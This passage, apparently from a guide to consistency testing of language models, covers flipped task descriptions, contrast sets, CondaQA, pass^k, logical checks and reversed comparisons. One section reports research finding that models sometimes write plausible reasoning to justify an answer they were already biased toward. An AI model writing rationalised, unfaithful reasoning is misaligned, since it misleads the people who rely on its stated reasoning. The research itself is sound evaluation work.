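Several of these flips require an answer that would normally be wrong. Developers train models to give correct answers, so a model might fail such a flip because it can't carry out the changed task or because its training still favours the original answer. Webson and Pavlick make a similar distinction between lack of competence and lack of compliance. The failure rate covers only items that the model can answer under the base description, so it rules out an inability to answer the original question but not an inability to carry out the flip.

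The wording of a response can help to separate reluctance from a failure to take in the instruction. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) includes a scheme for sorting replies to the instruction "give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions" into refusals, wrong answers with a hint or caveat, correct answers, and plain wrong answers. Refusals and caveats point to reluctance, while a correct answer could mean either. In their multiple-choice and sentiment tasks, Farajidizaji and Raina compared only the probabilities of the permitted answers, so the models could not refuse or add a caveat, and any reluctance would have looked the same as ignoring the flip.

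Asking a model for a fixed number of mistakes is a harder test of control. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) includes prompts that do this, such as one with ten easy questions and an instruction to answer exactly five correctly. There are 252 ways to choose which five to get right, so a language model has to grade the responses. On the English version, o3-mini scored 93.9% on this type of instruction, GPT-4.1 scored 30.8% and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored zero.

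Reasoning before answering seems to help: in English, Qwen3-235B scored 58.4% in the version that reasons first and 21.9% in the version that doesn't. This suggests that part of the difficulty is working out the truth and departing from it in a single step, which Farajidizaji and Raina also required when they turned reasoning off. But the reasoning version scored 94.6% on Chinese translations of the same instructions. A model that can plan five mistakes in Chinese can presumably do so in English, so inability explains at most part of its English score.

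Reluctance is a more plausible explanation for GPT-OSS-120B's low score than for any other model's. GPT-OSS-120B scored only 32.6% on deliberate mistakes in English, but between 63% and 85% on the benchmark's seven other types of unusual instruction, such as writing with intentional typing errors. It can evidently follow odd requests, and it is a reasoning model. But its low score could instead come from the careful counting needed to produce exactly five mistakes.

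Reluctance to say something false does not explain well the repeated answers that Yoon and colleagues found, because "Paris" is a true answer to "What is not the capital of Spain?" It also does not explain why the 9B Qwen model followed one request for the opposite sentiment but ignored another with the same meaning. The largest Qwen model showed little reluctance of any kind, failing only 0.5% to 4.2% of the time when told to choose incorrect options.

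An evaluator testing whether a model uses its description can avoid most of this uncertainty by choosing flips with truthful answers. "Is this review negative?" and "Can I hike to a canyon at this national park?" change the task without requiring the model to say anything false. A flip that demands a wrong answer is better for measuring whether a model will give a wrong answer when instructed to.

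## Contrast sets: changing the input and keeping the task

Editing the description tests whether a model uses its instructions, but not whether it reads the input properly. Contrast sets test this by editing the input and leaving the description alone. For example, the question might stay "Is this review positive?" while a few changed words make a favourable review unfavourable, so the correct answer changes from "yes" to "no".

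### The definition

Gardner and colleagues start from one item in an ordinary test set, which they call the pivot, x. The local decision boundary around x is the set of all inputs x′ within a small distance ε of it, each with its correct answer y′:

{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

Here d is some measure of how far apart two inputs are. A contrast set C(x) is any sample from this set, usually chosen so that y′ differs from the pivot's answer. Contrast consistency, which applies joint correctness to inputs, is the share of contrast sets in which the model answers every item correctly, including the pivot.

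The formula is inexact because there is no agreed way to measure the distance between two film reviews. Gardner and colleagues leave that to expert judgement. One of their edits changes a reviewer who had been "extremely tolerant" of a film and felt "quite sick" by the end into one who was "extremely amused" and felt "quite happy". The rest of the text is unchanged, including a remark about the film's bad newspaper review. A classifier that relies on that remark gives both versions the same label, so it gets one of them wrong.

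### Who writes the edits

The paper recommends that the people who built a dataset also write its contrast sets. They know which phenomena the dataset was meant to test, so they can list them first and then edit a sample of test items based on that list. They would have to explain all of this to crowd workers. A program can reword an item, but it would usually have to be able to do the task already to change the correct answer on purpose. Most edits took the researchers one to three minutes, or roughly 17 to 50 hours per thousand.

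Gardner and colleagues also kept models out of the editing process. A writer who sees a model's answers while editing will tend to keep the edits it gets wrong, so the finished set will reflect that model's quirks. They think it is acceptable to try a model on a few early edits to see which phenomena deserve attention, but not while writing the set.

This also separates contrast sets from adversarial examples, in which someone alters an input so that the model's answer changes although the correct answer doesn't. A contrast set mostly exposes models that give the same answer when the correct answer has changed.

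### Ten datasets in 2020

Gardner and colleagues wrote contrast sets for ten existing datasets and tested a strong model of the time on each. The results are in percent.

| Dataset | Task | Original items | Edited items | Consistency | Edits per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Judge a film review | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 1 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Say whether an argument supports a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 1 |
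| BoolQ | Answer a yes-or-no question about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 | 4.8 |
| DROP | Count, sort or calculate from a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 | 1.5 |
| NLVR2 | Say whether a sentence is true of two photographs | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 | 2.1 |
| MATRES | Say which of two events came first | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 | 1.7 |
| Quoref | Work out whom a passage refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 1.7 |
| UD English | Find what a phrase attaches to | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 | 1 |
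| ROPES | Apply a stated cause and effect to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 1 |
| MC-TACO | Judge how long or how often things happen | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 1 |

(The scores are F1 for DROP and Quoref and various kinds of accuracy for the rest.)

Every model did worse on the edited items, by between 4.6 and 25.7 points. Consistency was lower still, because it requires every answer in a group to be correct. The rows are hard to compare because the groups differ in size. A BoolQ group contains nearly six questions on average, and an IMDb group only two reviews.

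To check whether the edited items were simply harder, researchers who hadn't written the edits answered at least 100 original items and their edited versions from each of four datasets. On IMDb, their scores fell by 0.4 points and the models' by 9.6; on PERSPECTRUM, by 1.2 and 4.6; on ROPES, by 3.0 and 15.2; and on Quoref, by 6.8 and 15.1. Added difficulty therefore explains little of the models' loss on IMDb but perhaps close to half of it on Quoref. The paper gives no human consistency score, so we can't tell how many whole groups a careful person would get right.

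Recording the purpose of each edit helps locate the model's weakness. In a sample of 100 DROP edits, the model's F1 was 67.5% when the edit added a step of reasoning, 53.2% when it reversed part of the question ("shortest" to "longest"), and 47.3% when it changed the order of events. The original questions about order usually mention events in the same order as the passage, so a model could often do well on them without working out the dates.

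The parsing result shows most clearly what a joint score can add. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the words after "talks" describe the talks. In "They demanded talks with great urgency", they describe the demanding. An annotator made 150 pairs like this one, and the parser got both sentences right in 17.3% of them. It was right on 64.7% of the originals and 46.0% of the edited sentences, so it would have got both right in 30% of the pairs (0.647 × 0.460) if success on one sentence had no bearing on success on the other. Without the joint score, the two separate scores would look like a weak but real grasp of the distinction.

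The parser got both sentences right in 26 pairs, exactly one right in 114, and neither right in 10. Each sentence had only two plausible attachments, so we would expect a parser that made the same choice whatever came after "with" to get exactly one sentence right in each pair. Gardner and colleagues conclude that the parser had a fixed preference for each combination of verb, noun and preposition. It scored 95.7% on a standard parsing benchmark. Any one combination of these three words is rare, so an ordinary test set is unlikely to contain the two contrasting sentences needed to reveal the problem.

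### Editing the input and editing the description

The ZEST rule differs from a contrast set in several ways.

| | Contrast set | ZEST flip |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The input | The description, and probably the passages too |
| What stays the same | The task | The subject and most of the wording |
| What earns credit | A group of inputs, if every answer is right | A whole task of about 20 passages, if its F1 and its base's F1 both reach the threshold |
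| If only the edited version fails | The original earns nothing | The base task keeps its credit |
| Who wrote the edits | Researchers, usually the dataset's own authors | Crowd workers |
| New answers needed | One per edit | One per passage |

Under the ZEST rule, a model can miss one passage in twenty and still count as competent at 90, whereas a single error makes it fail a contrast set. But it needs only a few correct answers to pass a contrast set, while a ZEST task requires it to do well over many passages.

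The two tests also detect different shortcuts. Suppose the original review is "Amazing from the first scene to the last" and the edited one begins "Far from amazing". The blind model described earlier, which classifies reviews perfectly but ignores the description, passes this contrast set and fails the flip. Another model might follow the description but treat any review containing "amazing" as favourable. It passes the flip on the original review, answering "yes" to one question and "no" to the other, but fails the contrast set. Detecting both shortcuts requires both kinds of edit, ideally on the same reviews.

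### When a question is both input and description

In question answering, whether an edit changes the input or the task depends partly on how the evaluator sets up the test. One BoolQ contrast set keeps a passage about the athlete Deion Sanders and changes the question from whether he ever won a World Series to whether he ever played in one. Gardner and colleagues treat this as an edit to the input, because their task is to answer questions about passages and the input includes both the passage and the question. In ZEST, the question is the task description, so the same edit would change the task. In both cases, the model receives a passage and a question with a word or two changed.

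Weller and colleagues require a task description to apply to many passages, so the waterfall question describes a task by their standard, unlike the question about Sanders. But if an evaluator asked the waterfall question about just one park, it would be an ordinary reading question, even with the same wording.

Which text changed matters more for interpreting a result. Changing the question exposes a model that ignores the question, but it may not expose one that ignores the passage. Another BoolQ pair asks whether the president lives in the White House and whether George Washington did. Many people could answer both without reading the passage, and so could a language model. Editing the passage while keeping the question would catch a model that answers from memory. In the DROP contrast sets, some edits change the question and others change the dates in the passage.

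### CondaQA: paraphrases and changes of meaning in one group

Most contrast sets contain few paraphrases because their purpose is to change the answer. Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović (2022), in *CONDAQA*, put both kinds of edit in the same group. They took Wikipedia passages containing a negation, in any of over 200 forms, and had crowd workers rewrite each passage in three ways:

- A paraphrase edit keeps the meaning, such as "a rare form of the disease" for "an uncommon form".
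- A scope edit changes what the negation applies to. In a passage about the 2020 coronavirus outbreak, a ban on both selling and transporting alcohol becomes a ban on selling it only.
- An affirmative edit undoes the negation.

The workers then wrote questions about what the negated statement implied and answered each one for all four passages. The dataset has 14,182 question-answer pairs. Using crowd workers went against the earlier advice to leave contrast sets to experts, but the researchers used only 36, all of whom had passed a test, and gave them more than 15 rounds of feedback over about seven months.

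The table gives the results in percent. A pair consists of the original passage and one edited version, and the model must answer the same question correctly for both.

| | Accuracy | Paraphrase pair | Scope pair | Affirmative pair | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 47.8 | 51.5 | 16.5 | 8.7 | 1.4 |
| InstructGPT, reasoning step by step | 66.3 | 64.3 | 45.1 | 44.9 | 27.3 |
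| UnifiedQA-v2-3B, fine-tuned | 73.3 | 72.8 | 55.7 | 57.2 | 42.2 |
| People | 91.9 | 93.7 | 86.5 | 88.2 | 81.6 |

(Some joint scores exceed the accuracy because they cover only the questions with a reliable answer for all four passages.)

The first row shows why a group needs edits that change the meaning. A baseline that always gives the same answer gets more than half of the paraphrase pairs right, because both passages in a pair have the same correct answer. It gets only 8.7% of the affirmative pairs and 1.4% of the full groups right.

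UnifiedQA-v2-3B, the best model tested, does use the edited words to some extent. Scope edits changed the answer to 70.6% of questions and affirmative edits to 77.7%, so a model that ignored the edits could get at most about 29% of the scope pairs and 22% of the affirmative pairs right. UnifiedQA-v2-3B did much better than that. However, among questions it had answered correctly for the original passage, it was also right for 91.0% of the scope edits that did not change the answer, but for only 63.2% of those that did.

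The human accuracy figures are probably somewhat too high. For most of the test set, the researchers kept a question only if at least four of five people agreed on the answer, and they seem to have estimated human accuracy from the same five people's answers. If so, the estimate for those questions has to be at least 80%.

*Paraphrasing in Affirmative Terms Improves Negation Understanding* (2024) found that 40.5% of the paraphrases express the meaning without any negation, although the workers were not asked to remove it. These paraphrases make the groups harder for a model that merely reverses its answer when a negation disappears, because it would get many affirmative edits right but these paraphrases wrong. Researchers still use the joint score, and *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) calls it "arguably more important" than accuracy.

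### Training on whole groups

If models treat near-identical questions alike, one remedy is to train on them together. In ordinary training, a question and its flipped version may appear thousands of steps apart, so the model gets little sign that the changed word matters. Dua, Dasigi and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Instance Bundles for Reading Comprehension*, added a term to the training objective that compares the questions in a group directly. In its most successful form, for a question q with correct answer a and a flipped question q̃, the term to maximise is

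log [ p(a | q) / (p(a | q) + p(a | q̃)) ]

where p(a | q) is the probability that the model gives to answer a. Take the earlier pair about whether the plant genus Marsilea or Brabejum has more species, or less. Suppose the model gives "Marsilea" a probability of 0.6 for "more" and 0.5 for "less". The fraction is 0.6/1.1, or 0.55. If the probability for "less" drops to 0.1, the fraction rises to 0.86, even though the answer to the "more" question is no more confident than before. The term therefore rewards the model for letting its answer depend on the changed word. It works poorly alone, since it does nothing about the many wrong answers outside the group, so the researchers combined it with the usual objective.

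They tested it with T5-large on the comparison questions in HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, and generated the flipped versions with simple rules. Ordinary training gave 81.8% accuracy and got every question right in 51.2% of groups. Adding the flipped questions as separate training items raised these figures to 84.9% and 76.7%, and the new term raised them to 88.3% and 87.3%. About 70% of the improvement in the share of groups with every question right came from adding the flipped questions alone.

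The gains depended on having suitable groups. On the development set of ROPES, which already contains closely matched questions, the joint score rose from 52.1% to 64.7% and accuracy from 65.7% to 76.6%. On the ROPES test set, which differs more from the training data, accuracy rose only from 56.7% to 60.5%. Quoref has no such natural groups, so Dua and colleagues used the model's own alternative answers. The score rose from 84.8% to 85.0%, which they think is probably noise.

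Training of this kind makes the joint score harder to interpret. The HotpotQA groups used for both training and testing came from the same few rules, such as swapping "more" for "less", so a model could learn how those particular edits affect the answer. Gardner and colleagues did not provide training data built like their contrast sets, because it could have given models more shortcuts.

Dua and colleagues also tried showing the model both questions at test time and requiring it to assign a different answer to each. This raised the ordinary model's F1 from 79% to 85.5%. However, it would be a poor way to measure consistency, because with two questions and two answers, the model must get both right or both wrong. The joint score would therefore equal the accuracy.

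### Contrast pairs in 2026

Recent studies still find large gaps between accuracy on single items and on pairs. In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) tested whether models keep track of a user's changing requests. Each of their 480 pairs has two artificial dialogues that mention the same two values (such as two price ranges) and differ only in a final cue that determines which value now applies. The table shows results for five of the eight open-weight models.

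| Model | Single dialogues right | Both in a pair right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 43.4% | 2.7% |
| Llama-8B | 46.3% | 21.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 46.7% | 9.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 58.0% | 25.8% |
| Llama-70B | 84.2% | 72.1% |

Guessing between the two values would get 50% of single dialogues and 25% of pairs right. Qwen-7B did slightly worse than guessing on single dialogues, but it got only 13 of the 480 pairs right. By the published counts, it got exactly one dialogue right in 391 pairs, as a model would if it named the same value both times.

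Neither Llama-8B nor OLMo-7B can do the task, but they fail in different ways that the accuracy column doesn't show. They are almost equal on single dialogues, yet Llama-8B got more than twice as many pairs right. Its 21.0% is close to the 21.4% (0.463 × 0.463) expected if its two answers in each pair were independent, so its errors look like guesswork, while OLMo-7B more often seems to have stuck to one value.

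Dokme and Heck also trained a simple classifier to read the current value from each model's internal state just before it acted. For Llama-70B, the classifier was right 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance. The model itself was right 84.2% of the time, so in this case testing behaviour on pairs revealed an ability that the classifier did not detect.

The second study, *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (Yadav and Bhardwaj, 2026), reached a ceiling. It tests the detection of misogynistic comments in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English written in Roman letters. A typical pair contrasts a sentence that applies a slur to a woman with one that says it is wrong to call a woman that. Both contain the slur, so a filter that searches for it must get one wrong. The test has 416 items, of which 326 form 163 pairs.

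Five simple classifiers, such as word-frequency models, got between 53% and 71% of the pairs right. Two of them had the same accuracy, 76.7%, but one got 62.6% of the pairs right and the other 52.8%. On pairs where both texts contain a slur, the best classifier reached 92.8% accuracy and got 81.9% of the pairs right. A frontier language model, which the paper does not name, matched all 416 labels.

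That perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model had helped to write the benchmark and had seen its design, though not the labels, when it gave its answers. The items also come from only 40 sentence templates, so the 416 matching labels represent far fewer separate judgements. Yadav and Bhardwaj acknowledge that the result is an optimistic ceiling, but they also call it independent validation of the labels, which is hard to accept when the model helped to write the items. They supply a program for testing other models but did not run it.

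### What a ceiling means

When a model passes every pair, the set can no longer distinguish it from a better one. The joint score also becomes less informative as it approaches 100%. A model that gets 99% of the items right must get both items right in at least 98% of the pairs, so its joint score and its item accuracy can differ by at most one percentage point.

Pairing can still expose failures after models reach the ceiling on one set. Claude Opus 5 got none of the 25 ArchitectureIQ pairs fully right. Frontier models may easily distinguish using a slur from condemning it, and still fail to act on a small change when its consequences are harder to work out. A particular collection of edits does become less useful over time, especially if it has been public for years and may have entered later models' training data.

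Some sets also have a practical ceiling well below 100%. People got 81.6% of the CondaQA groups fully right, so a model that scored 90% would match the reference answers more reliably than individual people do. Gains above the human score could come from learning the annotators' habits as easily as from understanding negation.

Replacing exhausted contrast sets now takes little human work, because a language model can write edits that change the correct answer, which Gardner and colleagues thought too difficult to automate in 2020. They kept models out of the process to avoid bias, since edits selected for defeating a model make it look worse than it is. Having a model write and label the edits can introduce the opposite bias, because it is likely to produce edits it can already handle. An evaluator can reduce this bias by having people check the labels and by testing models that did not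 help write the edits.

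## Other consistency measures and what they leave out

Measuring joint correctness requires knowing the correct answer to every version of an item. These answers can be expensive to produce, and for some questions, such as forecasts, nobody knows them yet. Other consistency measures either don't use correct answers or use them to study a different problem, such as how much a model's success depends on luck. A model can score well on any of these measures and still fail a test with flipped descriptions.

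### Agreement across paraphrases

The simplest alternative is to count how often a model repeats its own answer when the wording changes. Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, give a model k paraphrases of a prompt, with random sampling turned off, and compute

PC@k = (number of paraphrases that get the most common answer) / k.

They call the average over all prompts Semantic Stability. It doesn't require correct answers, so a model can score higher by repeating a wrong one. When they asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight model, for the largest planet, its answers included Jupiter, Neptune and Saturn, and it scored 0.20. A compressed copy of the model answered "the largest planet is the sun" six times and scored 0.60.

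Flouro and Chadwick therefore insist on reporting stability together with accuracy. Their main result needs the same caution, especially since they work for the company that developed the compression method. Compression raised stability from 23.8% to 55.9%, but alongside this gain they report how well the model predicts text, not how accurate it is. On a separate set of 50 factual prompts, stability fell from 0.44 to 0.23.

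The film-review model that ignores its description would get a perfect stability score. Agreement is still useful for screening questions that have no answer key, because if a question has only one right answer and the model gives two, at least one is wrong.

### Paraphrastic consistency

Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How Often Are Errors in Natural Language Reasoning Due to Paraphrastic Variability?*, wanted to know how many of a model's errors come from the phrasing and how many from the problem itself. Their measure, paraphrastic consistency (PC), is the probability that a model gets two paraphrases of a problem both right or both wrong. If θ is the share of a problem's paraphrases that the model gets right, then

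PC = average of [θ² + (1 − θ)²] = 1 − 2 × average of [θ(1 − θ)].

The average of θ(1 − θ) is the within-item variance in Romanou and colleagues' brittleness score. Three invented models show how PC differs from joint correctness.

| Results on ten problems | Accuracy | PC | Right on every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight always right, two always wrong | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| Each problem right in four wordings out of five | 80% | 68% | 0% |
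| All ten always wrong | 0% | 100% | 0% |

PC can't fall below 1 − 2A(1 − A) for a model with accuracy A. That minimum is 68% at an accuracy of 80% and 90.5% at 95%. A PC of 91% would be nearly the worst possible result for a model with 95% accuracy, so PC is hard to interpret without knowing the model's accuracy.

To estimate PC, Srikanth and colleagues built ParaNLU, which has 7,782 human-written paraphrases of 1,000 commonsense reasoning problems. Their most accurate model, a fine-tuned RoBERTa, had a PC of around 90%. It was more consistent on machine-written paraphrases than on human ones in three of the four datasets. The human paraphrases varied more in vocabulary and sentence structure, so tests that use a language model to write the paraphrases may overstate how robust models are. But the human writers could also add small details, for example by changing "got a discount" to "saved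 10% with a coupon", which goes a little beyond rewording.

PC is a good choice for deciding what to fix. The first model in the table needs to get better at two of the problems, while the second can apparently solve all ten and needs to get better at reading them.

### Repeated runs of one prompt

A model that samples its words at random can succeed on one run and fail on the next, even with an identical prompt. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, measured this with pass^k, the probability that k independent runs of a task all succeed. If c out of n runs succeed, the estimate for that task is

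C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With eight successes in ten runs, pass^4 is 70/210, or 33%.

The tasks in τ-bench are customer-service requests that a model handles by talking to a simulated customer and changing a database. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single run, but its pass^8, the chance of completing the same task on all eight runs, was about 25%. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would be about 2%, so GPT-4o must have been reliable on some tasks and poor on others. The simulated customer is a language model that words its requests differently each time, so some of the failures may come from wording.

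When a test repeats the same prompt, pass^k measures only randomness. The blind film-review model would succeed on every run of the base description. Reliable@k varies the prompts instead.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with repeated runs and paraphrased instructions. Its consistency score for a task with success rate p is (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails. The paper found low consistency in all 15 models, even with the sampling temperature set to zero where the provider allowed it.

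For paraphrases, the measure is the accuracy on reworded instructions divided by the accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. This ratio doesn't show whether the model solved the same tasks under both wordings. A model that solved only tasks 1 to 50 under the original wording and only tasks 51 to 100 under the paraphrase would score 1 without solving any task under both.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) also varied the runs and the wording. Success fell from 96.9% to 88.1% under the altered instructions, but some of these contained distractions and corrections as well as paraphrases.

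The pass^k metric, which measures how often a model succeeds on all k attempts at the same task, matters to someone deploying a model to issue refunds, because customers will make the same request many times. It is also a useful control for a paraphrase test, as Dong and colleagues' repeated IFEval prompts show.

### Logical relations between answers

*BECEL* (Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz, 2022) goes beyond paraphrases to test several relations that should hold between a model's answers. It changes the inputs but not the task descriptions.

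| Type | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | A paraphrase gets the same answer | A reworded review keeps its label |
| Negational | A reversed meaning gets a different answer | An entailed sentence becomes a contradiction when "not" reverses it |
| Symmetric | Swapping two texts leaves the answer unchanged | Whether two sentences mean the same thing |
| Transitive | Two answers determine a third | If a word has one sense in sentences A and B, and in B and C, it has that sense in A and C |
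| Additive | Two texts with the same label keep it when joined | Two favourable reviews make one favourable text |

Each rule holds only for some tasks. Symmetry, for example, does not apply to entailment, because "a poodle is asleep" entails "a dog is asleep" but not the reverse.

Accuracy can hide violations of these rules. Suppose a model judges ten pairs of sentences and gets two wrong, then gets two different pairs wrong when the sentences are in the opposite order. It is 80% accurate both times, but it contradicts itself on four of the ten pairs.

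The results for RoBERTa-large show why one type of check can't replace another. On MRPC, where the model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing, it changed its answer for only 8.4% of paraphrases, but failed to change it for 84.2% of the sentences with a reversed meaning. On SNLI, the inference dataset, that failure rate was only 5.9%. The researchers attribute the low SNLI rate to an artifact of the dataset, in which almost 68% of the training examples with a negation in the hypothesis are contradictions. A model that simply associates "not" with contradiction would therefore pass this logical check by using a shortcut.

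An "unknown" option creates another loophole. In *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding*, a 2026 paper on three-way logical questions, the negation rule turns "true" into "false" but leaves "unknown" unchanged, so a model that always answered "unknown" would never break the rule.

This loophole matters for recent models. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) uses 350 groups of five questions, each made up of a base question and four logical rewrites. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions about "all" and "some", and all 119 answers were wrong according to the answer key. A group with that answer to all five questions would pass a check for consistency alone, but it would fail Gu and Chen's test, which requires all five answers to be correct.

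The results also show that logical rewrites can expose a weakness that an ordinary paraphrase test would mostly miss. GPT-5.4-mini, without extra reasoning, got 98.9% of the base questions right but only 60.3% of the groups. It answered both the base question and its passive-voice version correctly in 98.7% of cases. For the contrapositive, which turns "if it is raining, the ground is wet" into "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining", the figure was 72.4%.

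Some rules are easy to satisfy by chance. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, measure how demanding a rule is by taking the share of all possible answer combinations that satisfy it and computing −log₂ of that share. For yes-or-no answers:

- A transitive rule ("if the first two are yes, so is the third") allows seven of eight combinations, which gives 0.19 bits.
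- A negation rule ("the two answers must differ") allows two of four, which gives 1 bit.
- Joint correctness on a pair allows one of four, which gives 2 bits.

They then rescale a model's score so that chance counts as zero:

adjusted score = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance).

A model that satisfies a negation rule 90% of the time gets an adjusted score of 0.8, but the same rate on a transitive rule gives only 0.2. BECEL reduces this problem by testing transitivity only when the model got the first two answers right.

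### Checks that need no correct answer

Logical relations are most useful when nobody can check the answers directly. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the general rule that if a set of inputs has a known relation P, the true answers must have a known relation Q. For example, a team's chance of winning the World Cup can't be higher than its chance of surviving the group stage. If the model's answers lack Q, at least one is wrong, but the check does not show which.

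Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-4 on questions about future events. They scored each consistency violation from 0 to 1 and counted it as strong if the score was above 0.2.

| Check | Rule | Strong violations |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | The probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1 | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Different wordings get the same probability | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | A total, such as the number of people who have climbed Everest, never falls over time | 16.0% |
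| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 58.8% |

Asking the paraphrase questions several times in identical wording showed that randomness explained less than 20% of the strong violations, so most of the inconsistency came from changes in wording.

The method works even on systems that are better than any human, such as the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. Rotating a chessboard with no pawns and no castling rights leaves the position equivalent, so the engine's evaluation should stay the same. In 0.09% of 200,000 generated positions, it changed by more than 0.5 on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win).

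Passing these checks is weak evidence of good forecasting. A model that gave every event a probability of 50% would satisfy the negation, paraphrase and Bayes checks perfectly. Improving on one check may also not improve results on another. When the researchers told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong negation violations fell to 2.9%, but strong paraphrase violations rose from 13 to 18 of the 104 questions.

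### Reversed comparisons

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, used contradictions to study the reasoning that models write before they answer. They asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and separately "Is Y bigger than X?" for 4,834 pairs of things with different values, so one correct answer is always "yes" and the other "no". If a model keeps giving the same answer to both, with a plausible argument each time, it may be writing the argument to fit an answer it was already likely to give.

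In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of a salt flat in Argentina. It answered "no" in 198 of 200 runs, and in the published example it correctly reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it still answered "no" in 126 of 200 runs, although the correct answer is "yes". In the published example for that question, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

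Arcuschin and colleagues flagged a pair of questions only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers to similar questions had to lean toward "yes" or "no" by at least 5%. That lean also had to favor the wrong answer on the question the model did worse on. The share of pairs flagged ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini. Checking these conditions requires the correct answers. The conditions also exclude milder contradictions, so even a share of 0.04% doesn't show that a model almost never contradicts itself.

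The results do not prove that the models rationalised because, as Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge, a change in wording might lead a model to recall different facts. They also found signs of the bias inside the models before the written reasoning began, which counts against this explanation. A model that consistently placed the Ajay River in Chile would pass the consistency test, because its two answers would be opposite, even though both would be wrong.

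### Comparisons that contradict the model's own numbers

A model may get a comparison wrong because it lacks the facts or because it doesn't use them. To separate these explanations, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two rivers is longer and how long each one is in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*. They did the same for nine other quantities, such as the heights of buildings. Internal consistency is the share of comparisons that agree with the model's own numbers.

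The ten open-weight models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, would have been right more often if they had compared their own numbers. Many of their choices followed shortcuts, such as picking the more famous item or the item in a particular position in the question. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position it tended to pick. Most models also did worse when the question asked for the smaller item, although the difference was negligible for Qwen3-32B.

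When a reply contained several numbers, the researchers used the one closest to the truth, which favours the numerical answers and may exaggerate the gap somewhat. Reasoning before answering raised the Qwen3 models' accuracy by 5 to 9 points and their internal consistency by about as much, but contradictions remained. In some of the written reasoning, the model seemed to choose first and produce supporting numbers afterwards, much as Arcuschin and colleagues suspected.

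Internal consistency is the right measure for finding knowledge that a model has but doesn't apply. It can't detect errors in that knowledge, since a model that has learned the wrong lengths for two rivers can still give a comparison that matches those lengths.

### The measures side by side

| Measure | What varies | What should happen | Correct answers needed? | Failure it catches | Failure it misses |
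|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint correctness with a flip | Task description | Right answers under both descriptions | Yes | Ignoring the description | Shortcuts that fit both descriptions |
| Semantic Stability | Wording | The same answer | No | Answers that change with the wording | The same wrong answer every time |
| Paraphrastic consistency | Wording | Both right or both wrong | Yes | Errors caused by phrasing | Problems the model always gets wrong |
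| pass^k | Only chance, if the prompt is identical | Success on every run | Yes | Success by luck | Ignoring the description |
| BECEL's logical types | Meaning, order or combination of texts | Answers that fit the rule | Yes, to choose valid items for some types | Contradictions | Wrong answers that fit the rule |
| Forecasting checks | Related questions about events | Forecasts that fit together | No | Impossible combinations of forecasts | Uninformative forecasts, such as always 50% |
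| Reversed comparisons | Order of the two things compared | Opposite answers | Yes, under the published conditions | A lean toward "yes" or "no" | Consistent use of wrong facts |
| Internal consistency | Whether the question asks for a comparison or a number | A comparison that matches the numbers | No | Failure to use known facts | Faithful comparison of wrong numbers |

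## How to read and compare joint scores

A joint score of 60% on pairs is the best possible result for a model with 60% accuracy and the worst possible result for a model with 80% accuracy.

### The range at a given accuracy

Suppose a model answers every input under two descriptions. Let p be its accuracy over all the answers, j the share of inputs it gets right under both descriptions, and e the share it gets right under exactly one. A fully right pair contributes two right answers and a half-right pair contributes one, so 2p = 2j + e, or

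j = p − e/2.

The joint score is therefore at most p, and it equals p when no pair is half right. It is also at least 2p − 1, because j = 2p − (j + e) and j + e can't exceed 1. The minimum is zero when accuracy is below 50%. If the model is equally accurate on both versions and its errors on one are independent of its errors on the other, the joint score is p².

| Average accuracy | Lowest joint score | If errors are independent | Highest joint score |
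|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| 65% | 30% | 42% | 65% |
| 75% | 50% | 56% | 75% |
| 90% | 80% | 81% | 90% |
| 95% | 90% | 90% | 95% |

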